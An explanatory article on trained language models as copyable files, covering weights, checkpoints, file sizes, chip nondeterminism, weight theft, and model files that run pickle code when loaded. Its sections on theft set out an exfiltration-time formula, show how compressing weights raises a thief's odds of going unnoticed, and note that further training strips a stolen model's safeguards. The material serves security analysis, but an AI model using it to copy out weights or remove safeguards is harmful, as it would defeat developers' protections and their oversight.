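# Trained AI models as portable files: theft, tampering, versions and tracking

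## A trained model as a file

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers called weights, which are set by a training algorithm rather than chosen by a programmer. The algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's answers to example questions are close to the right ones. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have billions of weights, and the biggest have more than a trillion. The developer saves the weights to disk during training and again when it ends. Anyone who has the file can copy it, send it abroad, run the model or train it further.

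The AI industry depends on this portability. Developers train a model in one data centre and serve it from many, and researchers download each other's models to build on them. But it also lets a thief copy a model without its owner noticing and a middleman alter one in transit, and it leaves companies and governments unsure how many copies exist and where they run. How serious these problems are depends on what the file holds and what else a person needs to use it.

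### The parts of a model

A working language model consists of an architecture, weights, a tokenizer and a configuration. The architecture is the fixed sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, and the weights are the numbers those calculations use. *Serialization semantics*, part of the manual for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes a small network with thirteen weights. The network takes four numbers, combines them into two, replaces any negative result with zero, and combines the two into one. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first layer gives 0.4563 + 0.0300 = 0.4863 and 0.2827 − 0.1316 = 0.1511. Both are positive, so they pass through unchanged, and the second layer gives 0.6533 × 0.4863 + 0.3413 × 0.1511 − 0.1112, or about 0.258. With thirteen other numbers, the same code would compute a different function. Removing the rule about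 negative values, which is in the code rather than the weights, would also change the function.

Language models need a tokenizer to turn text into numbers that the network can calculate with. The tokenizer splits text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and looks up a number for each. In *Models*, a course page from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models, "Hello, I'm a single sentence!" becomes twelve numbers. The first, 101, marks the start of the text, and the second, 8667, stands for "Hello". Which number stands for which token is arbitrary, but the weights depend on it, so with another model's tokenizer the network would receive the numbers of the wrong words.

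The configuration records settings such as the number of layers and their width. A chat model also comes with a template that formats the conversation before tokenization, and this template can change the output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the template for Meta's Llama 3.2 puts a date into the prompt. When their test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of prompts showed differences between chips that were caused by the date. The team had to hold the date constant to measure the effect of the chips themselves.

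### Saving and reloading

Serialisation means writing a model from memory to a file, and deserialisation means rebuilding the model from that file. PyTorch first collects the weights into a list of named blocks of numbers, such as "l0.weight" for the main block of the first layer. It then writes an uncompressed archive containing the raw numbers, a description of how they fit together, and the byte order, since some processors store a number's bytes in the opposite order from others.

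To reload the model, a program builds an empty network of the same architecture, reads the file and copies each named block into its place. If the names and shapes match, the new network computes what the old one did. Hugging Face's library automates this with a folder of two files, one for the configuration and one for the weights. The library reads the configuration, picks the code for that architecture and fills in the weights. For large models, it splits the weights over several files and adds an index of which file holds which block, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* shows. Some formats can also carry program code that runs on loading, which makes a stranger's model file a security risk.

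### Checkpoints, and what resuming requires

Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips fail. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training Llama 3, according to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model during training, at short intervals. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models from a university group that saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. While pre-training its largest model, the group went back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions, mostly because the training error had suddenly jumped.

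A checkpoint for resuming holds more than the weights. At each step the training algorithm computes a gradient for every weight, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. The usual algorithm, Adam, does not act on the latest gradient g alone. It keeps two running averages for every weight, and with the K2 Team's settings it updates them like this:

- m becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g
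- v becomes 0.95 × v + 0.05 × g²

The weight then moves by an amount proportional to m divided by the square root of v. The averages m and v are the optimiser state. *FastPersist* (2024) adds the position in the training data and the step-size schedule to what a checkpoint should hold.

Specialists disagree about how much is lost when training resumes from the weights alone. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimiser state essential for restarting, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of spikes and noisy updates without it. But the K2 Team discarded it halfway through pre-training its largest model, when it also changed the mix of data. The team then raised the step size gradually from near zero over 1,000 steps and trained for another 240,000. The average error was 0.88 before the switch, 1.10 just after it and 0.98 at the end, but because the data had also changed, these figures cannot isolate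 the effect of the reset.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports a controlled comparison at a much smaller scale, in which a model with 405 million weights was trained further, once with the old optimiser state and once without it. The two runs differed at first but ended with similar errors after 40 billion tokens, because each step multiplies the old content of v by 0.95, leaving 0.6% of it after 100 steps and less than 0.004% after 200. In a short test in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), the run that kept its optimiser state did worse than the run that started with a fresh one, though the two also followed different step-size schedules.

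Both sides can be right, because they have different aims. An engineer repairing a crashed training run needs the optimiser state so that the run continues exactly as it would have done. A new holder who wants to adapt the model needs only the weights, a short warm-up, and the data and computing power that any training takes. They also lack the more precise copy of the weights that developers keep during training, but the model already runs on the rounded ones.

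Most adaptation is fine-tuning, which means training a trained model further, usually on far less data than the original training used. The K2 Team's last round of fine-tuning for its largest model used about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the 15.1 trillion used in pre-training. Modest amounts of further training can change a model substantially. The French company Mistral gave its Large 4 model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and the model's score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

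### How large the files are

A model file's size is very nearly the number of weights times the space each one takes. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 1 trillion weights takes 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits per weight, it takes 0.5 TB. The rule fits real files well. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model has 379.167 billion weights, and its file is 758 gigabytes.

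A training checkpoint is several times larger. In the usual mixed-precision method, the chips do most of the calculation with 16-bit weights, but the optimiser also keeps a 32-bit master copy, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam's two averages take 32 bits each. Han and colleagues give the resulting sum as 14 bytes per weight:

| Content of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | With 1 trillion weights |
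|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of gradients (m) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of squared gradients (v) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Some sources, such as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), give a figure of 16 bytes per parameter, which is the memory needed during training. The extra 2 bytes hold the current gradients, which a checkpoint can leave out because the next step computes new ones. Checkpoints can also be smaller than 14 bytes per parameter. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compressed the optimiser state and cut checkpoint size by more than half, with no measurable loss of quality in their tests.

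Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. One simple method divides a group of weights by a common scale and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. The first four weights in PyTorch's small network are 0.1400, 0.4563, −0.0271 and −0.4406. With a scale of 0.0652, they become 2, 7, 0 and −7, and multiplying these by the scale gives roughly 0.130, 0.456, 0 and −0.456. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size, though the scales take a little room too. The model changes slightly, and nobody can recover the lost digits from the smaller file. Mistral's quantised version of Large 4, a model with 1 trillion weights, runs on four Nvidia data-centre chips, which together could not hold the 16-bit version.

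Large 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. So is Kimi K3, which according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page has 2.8 trillion weights and would fill 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the hosts it chooses, and customers send questions and receive answers. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The K2 Team has since published its training data, code and 380 checkpoints along with its weights, but that remains unusual. With most open-weight models, users can run and retrain the model but cannot repeat its original training.

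### Four properties of a model file

A digital copy of a model has the same bits as the original, and so does a copy of that copy. Anyone with access to both files can check this by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from each file that in practice change whenever any bit of the file changes. A quantised or fine-tuned model has a different hash from the original and is a new model derived from it, however similar the two may seem in use.

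Copying a model file leaves the original in place, and the owner can keep using it to serve customers as before. The owner loses only exclusive possession, so the theft may go unnoticed, whereas the owner of a stolen laptop would find it missing.

*Independence from a particular machine.* Any computer can run the model if it has software that supports the architecture and enough memory. The K2 Team offers its smallest model for phones, while its largest needs a server with several data-centre chips.

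*Resumability.* Anyone who has the file can resume training from where it stopped. The continuation is exact if the file is a full checkpoint, which includes the optimiser state, and approximate if the file contains only the weights.

### One file on different chips

The same model file can produce different text on different chips. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, bfloat16 can represent numbers only in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 again rounds down to 1. Each type of chip splits long sums to suit its circuits, so results from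 two types can differ in the last digits.

These differences can change which token the model picks next. Cooper and colleagues ran three small language models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same weights, prompts and software, and had the models always choose the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got a different text on at least one pair of chips. At about 1% of positions, the two best tokens were within 0.1 of each other on the models' logarithmic scale, and changing the chip typically shifted that gap by 0.06. These figures imply that changing the chip changes the choice of perhaps two tokens in a thousand. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has a chance of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 86%, of diverging somewhere, and after the first different token the model is continuing a different text.

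Differences in a model's text do not necessarily mean differences in its ability. Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but the competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1 point.

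Engineers can remove most of the divergence. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and those layers then produced identical bits on all three chip types. Across twelve pairings of model and test, the outputs still differed on only one problem, and the final answer there was the same. It is not yet known whether the method works on chips from other manufacturers.

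A model keeps its abilities when its file is moved to another machine, though the exact wording of its answers may change. Two computers with identical files can give different answers to the same prompt, so a few mismatched answers do not show that the files differ.

### Hinton's immortal and mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, calls this separation of model and machine "immortal" computation. He contrasted it with "mortal" computation in a December 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, and in lectures the following year. Digital computers use a lot of energy, and need very precise manufacture, so that every machine carries out the same instructions in the same way. Hinton says in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this lets the same model run on physically different hardware, which makes it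 immortal. According to the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, the model survives the destruction of its computers as long as its connection strengths, or weights, are stored somewhere. Strictly, somebody must also keep the architecture and the tokenizer.

The alternative he describes is analogue hardware that calculates with physical quantities such as voltages and uses very little power. No two such chips are quite alike. A learning algorithm could exploit the quirks of a particular chip even if nobody could describe them accurately, much as learning in a brain uses that brain's own cells. The weights would then be of little use on any other chip. "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge," Hinton writes. A newer chip could be trained to imitate the older one's outputs, but he calls this process slow and painful.

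Digital copies of a model can share what they learn much faster. Suppose N copies start from the same weights w, study different data and arrive at the changes Δ₁ to Δ_N. Each copy can then adopt w + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N)/N and so benefit from data it never saw. Hinton considers this a main reason why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, a multiple that is a rough estimate from a lecture. Sharing of this kind is routine in training. The K2 Team's chips each processed a share of every batch and combined their gradients after each step, which gives the same result, apart from rounding, as one enormous machine processing the whole batch.

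Copies trained separately for longer can still be merged, though some of what they learned is lost. The K2 Team trained five specialists from one checkpoint of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Merging their weights into one model took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains. A final round of fine-tuning then targeted the remaining gaps.

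People disagree about how sharp the line between mortal and immortal would be in practice. In *Hinton* (2023), a LessWrong forum writer called the gears to ascension expects that engineers could scan an analogue chip, transfer an approximate copy to another chip and then correct the copy by having it imitate the original, which would work better than imitation alone. A commenter on the same post doubts that anyone would want mortal machines unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because being able to duplicate a trained model is so valuable. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require hardware of this kind, partly because of energy use. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton told an audience in Cambridge in May 2023 that large-scale digital computation is probably far better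 at acquiring knowledge, in part because nobody has found a learning procedure for analogue hardware that scales as well as the digital one. The models in wide use today are all digital, so proposals to tie them to particular chips would have to deliberately add the dependence on hardware that analogue systems already have.

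## Stealing a model by copying its weights

Weight theft means obtaining a copy of a model's weights without permission from whoever controls them. The copy may contain the exact weights or numbers calculated directly from them, as in a quantised version.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. This imitates the other model's abilities without access to its weights, but less exactly than copying the weights would. Research know-how can also leak, for example when an engineer changes jobs and takes along a method for making training cheaper. Whoever learns the method still has to gather data and pay for a training run.

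In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of the American developer Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the way in stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could cut the contractors off because they had no copy of the model, which it could not have done to someone who had the file.

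An attacker can also recover some of a model's weights just by sending it questions. As Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, earlier researchers extracted the exact final layer of a deployed model this way. An attacker would still need the other layers to have a working model.

### Why the owner may not notice

Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so the owner can only notice the copying itself, for instance through an unusual log-in or a large outgoing transfer. Owners often miss these signs when the thief has valid credentials. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. In autumn 2026 an attacker used the supplier's credentials to read driver's licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).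 A model file accessible with the same credentials would have been equally exposed.

The owner is unlikely to find out later either, because the thief can run the copy on machines that never contact the developer.

### What the thief saves and still needs

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Closed models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

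According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees know, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would have bought about 200 billion tokens. A single copy may need only a few chips, as with Mistral's quantised Large 4. But a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, or run thousands of copies at once, needs thousands of chips, which cannot be copied the way weights can.

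This may be why criminal gangs have sought access to running models. Google's security teams call stealing a company's language model credentials and reselling the access "LLMjacking". In some cases the teams saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Weight theft is likely to appeal most to states and companies that already have data centres, because the thief has to supply their own chips instead of using ones the victim pays for.

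The thief also escapes the developer's controls. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not come with the file, and further training can remove the safeguards inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, potentially without any of the mitigations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival country could erase years of technological lead with one theft and intensify the race to build more powerful AI.

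### RAND's attackers and security levels

A claim that a model is secure against theft is of little use unless it specifies the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined five matching security levels. A developer at level 3 can probably stop attackers of class 3 and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
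|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

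The team also listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to tampered equipment. It included vectors if it found evidence of their use in a real attack on some digital system, and made exceptions where most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack likely, or where several experts testified to attacks that are not public. It then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector.

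Those estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior or security staff at leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. Most of the 32 commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. The estimates are informed guesses about attacks, most of which either have not happened to AI companies or have not been disclosed.

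What attackers in each class can do may also be changing. A September 2026 threat report on misuse of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals (Anthropic, 2026). If so, one person with a few thousand dollars can now attempt things for which RAND's table assumes ten experts. Defenders have the same tools, so the net effect is uncertain, but a developer that met level 3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since is probably less secure today.

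### What developers have promised

The evaluation group METR found measures to protect weights in 11 of the company safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies mostly describe targets, and it is hard to tell from them what level of protection a company has reached.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of several dangerous abilities. For models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks or manipulate opinion on a large scale, it recommends "2+", or level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost. The framework adopts RAND's goals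 for each level but not RAND's specific measures. It does not state which level Google's own systems meet.

Google chose 2+ for weapons, which may look low, because it expects the people who would gain most from such a model to have low to medium resources and to be unlikely to match a class 3 attacker at stealing weights. That reasoning holds only if the thief is also the user. A capable group could steal the model and publish it, and then the weakest attackers would have it too.

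Anthropic uses its own scale, on which ASL-3 is the standard for its more dangerous models. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to judge whether such a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally.

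This is a weaker promise than Anthropic used to make. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if it alone paused, less careful companies would take the lead. It has promised research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but has not committed to solving the problem by a certain date.

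An outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which would stop criminals and insiders but not states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly cites research that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. RAND judged that no one could reach level 5 in 2024 without help from national security agencies.

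A company's stated level is mainly its own opinion, because outsiders have little way of checking any of these claims. A separate RAND study describes several arrangements that could change this: government-enforced standards, a government programme that approves developers for federal use, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer government cooperation.

### How long a copy takes

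The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 1 trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 31 hours |
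| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Weights at a sixteenth of their 16-bit size | 0.125 TB | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

A model's size alone therefore gives little protection. An insider who can plug in a portable drive does not need the network. The need to avoid attention slows down a remote thief, who may be able to use only a small fraction of the connection's capacity.

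Brown and colleagues built a simple model of such a theft. In their scenario, an attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model for customers, and has to get the weights out within the traffic that the server normally sends. The number of days needed is

T = (M / c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the factor by which the thief has compressed it. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the traffic to those accounts that can carry stolen data. The bottom of the fraction is thus the amount the thief can take per day. The paper has M × c on top, because its c is a fraction such as 1/32. Dividing by 32 gives the same result.

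If the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days to copy the model finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. Suppose p is 1% and copying the uncompressed model would take 160 days. The thief's chance of success is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. Compressing the model sixteenfold shortens the copying to 10 days and raises the chance to about 90%.

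How much compression helps depends heavily on p:

| Daily chance of detection | Success in 160 days | Success in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 90% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 35% |

A defender who almost never notices intruders will probably lose the model whether or not the thief compresses it, but with better monitoring, compression can determine whether the theft succeeds. Nobody knows the true value of p for any AI company. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% for their own estimates, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep the risk low.

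The paper acknowledges that the formula also leaves things out. It keeps p the same however fast the data flows, although a thief who takes more per day probably runs a higher risk that day. It ignores the chance that someone might notice the computing power used to compress a huge model on the victim's servers. Detection on one day also may not be independent of detection on the next, because a monitoring system that can't detect a certain kind of transfer on day 1 will still miss it on day 160.

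The kind of service affects how long a theft takes as much as compression does. Under the paper's upper estimates for N and s, copying out a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take about 6,000 days if the service sends only text, or about 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than 4 with it. Images are far larger than text, so the service sends out more data each day and a thief can hide more stolen data in that traffic.

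### Compressing a model before copying it

Ordinary quantisation has to leave the model ready to run, but a thief can accept a copy that does not work at first and repair it later by fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file can be if it only has to be repairable. Their method replaces small groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical patterns, repeats this for the remaining error, and then briefly trains the rebuilt model to recover lost performance.

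They tested it on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
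| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. A network with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the model's knowledge must have been preserved in the compressed file.

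The exam score understates the damage, however. The researchers also measured how well the models predict ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's average error rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. This might matter more than a point or two on an exam to a thief who wants a model for long, difficult tasks.

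The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one received, so the two results are not comparable. At about 3 bits the new method had no advantage over AQLM, a method designed for models that must stay ready to run, but at 1.5 bits it scored 48.5% against AQLM's 34.0%.

Brown and colleagues suggest that Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights might shrink 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. This figure, the paper's most alarming, is an extrapolation. The team measured the difference between the compressed and original weights and found it small, but did not fully test what the compressed model could do. The paper also has no results for models with a trillion weights, and its evidence that larger models compress better comes from the same measurements of weight error.

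Companies often serve models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, so a thief may find a file that is already compressed. A 4-bit file is a quarter of the 16-bit size. Compressing it further to about 1 bit per weight makes the theft four times faster, compared with sixteen times when starting from a 16-bit file.

### Making theft slower and easier to trace

Developers can restrict which people and programs may read the complete weights. Most employees and programs only need to use the model, so a company can give them an interface that returns answers without giving access to the file. It can also cap the total data leaving the servers, which works well for text. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, a text service with 100 million daily users sends out about 3 TB a day, while the model takes up 3.6 TB, so a thief who replaced a full day's traffic with weights still could not copy the whole model.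 Adding one image per user makes the daily traffic about 50 times larger, so Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound.

The paper's attempts to protect a model by changing its weights had mixed results. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Changing the weights at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together, gives limited protection because an attacker can undo much of the change. A hidden mark recording where and when a copy was made took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short round of fine-tuning, but the paper did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark could help an owner show where a stolen copy came from, though it cannot stop a theft. *AI Security Priorities* proposes protected hardware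 that never releases readable weights, which would give stronger protection.

### Known incidents

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them publicly online. RAND counts one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing LLaMA and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, one of whom passed them on. Meta has since released many models openly, so the LLaMA leak now matters mainly because it showed that a developer cannot take back a file once it is circulating.

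As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weights being stolen from a developer's own systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is weak evidence that such theft is rare, because a thief may leave no trace and a victim may prefer not to publish what it finds. Attackers have broken into AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, rather than model weights.

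The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, reached model weights. On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. When it published its first notice three days later, it had seen no sign that model data had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's bulletins. On 23 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. From there, they reached Fireworks' development systems the next day and ran their own program. Fireworks detected this the same day.

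On 9 November Fireworks announced that the attackers had also reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links these losses to the first breach, whereas 杨 lists them for the two breaches together. If Claims Journal is right, Fireworks took about a month to find out that weights were affected.

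"Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that parts of the files were missing. A thief could continue training an unfinished model, but a file with missing layers may be worth little. The attackers belonged to a criminal group that wanted credentials to resell, and they may have had no particular interest in the weights. Greig describes the attacks as part of the wider wave of LLMjacking. The affected models belonged to a few customers, and none of the reports identifies a leading developer's main model among them. The case shows that an ordinary break-in can put weights at risk through a supplier's supplier, at a company whose customers may not know where all their files are.

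### Does theft matter less than it seems?

Distillation may be a more practical way for a commercial competitor to catch up than stealing weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). By contrast, no theft of a leading model's weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025.

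Distillation is easier to detect than theft of the weights, because a distiller has to send large numbers of questions through the developer's own service, where the developer can record them and block the accounts. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the original. The distiller also needs chips for training as well as for running the model, and cannot distil a model that the developer keeps private. A thief who reaches the right server gets all of a model's abilities at once, including those blocked in the public version.

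Knowledge of how to train models may be a more valuable secret than the weights. A stolen model is one finished product, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Know-how is also harder to guard, because some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on weights, lists 44 ways to steal such insights and defines five security levels for them. Protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which would slow down the research the company is trying to protect.

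Money for security may be better spent on protecting weights than know-how, even if know-how is worth more. Weights are large files in known places, and few people need to read them in full. RAND chose to study them partly for this reason, and partly because they combine the results of the data, methods and computing power used in training. A thief who steals only the methods still needs the data and computing power. But the more a rival already knows about training, and the more chips it has, the less time a developer gains by keeping its weights safe.

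A stolen model also loses value over time, because it gives a competitor an advantage only until the competitor can buy or download something as good. Google accepts this argument in its framework, reserving the right to apply less security if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. Closed models are still more capable than open-weight ones on average, so a thief gains a temporary lead.

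The danger of misuse falls less as a model ages. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. A thief could also use a model that does AI research to build a successor before the stolen model goes out of date. Google thinks that models which only speed up research will depend on the systems and working methods around them, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. But it fears that anyone with enough computing power could use a model that fully automates the research to reach far more powerful AI in a short time. It therefore recommends level 4 for such models despite the harm to innovation, and insists that the whole field would have to adopt it.

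## Model files that run code when opened

A model file can harm the person who opens it. Some files contain instructions that the computer carries out while it loads the model, and whoever wrote the file chose those instructions. A researcher who opens such a file may give a stranger control of the machine, including any passwords, data or other models on it. The instructions run before anyone uses the model, and the model itself may work normally.

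### How pickle rebuilds a model

Most of these attacks use pickle, a file format built into the programming language Python. Pickle is convenient for research because it can save almost any Python object. It saves an object by writing a small program that rebuilds it. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces pickle's spread in AI to 2018, when PyTorch adopted it as its official format. A PyTorch file uses a pickle program to describe how the model's numbers fit together.

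To load the file, Python works through the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. For a simple model, the instructions might be:

1. Fetch the template for this kind of network, which programmers call a class.
2. Create an empty object from the template.
3. Fill in the saved contents, such as the layers and their weights.
4. Stop, and return the object on top of the stack.

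A pickle file can contain an instruction that fetches any class or function on the computer, and another that calls the function with inputs from the file. Pickle allows this because restoring some objects takes more than copying their data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an object that has to read its weights from a second file.

An attacker can use the same instructions to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with their own command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the command deletes every file on the machine. The command comes before the model's own instructions, so if it were less destructive, the model would then load as usual and the user might notice nothing. Programmers have known about the danger since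 at least 2011.

### From programs to plain numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to store weights without any executable code. According to Hugging Face, the first 8 bytes of the file give the length of a header. The header, written in JSON, a common notation for structured data, lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file contains the weights.

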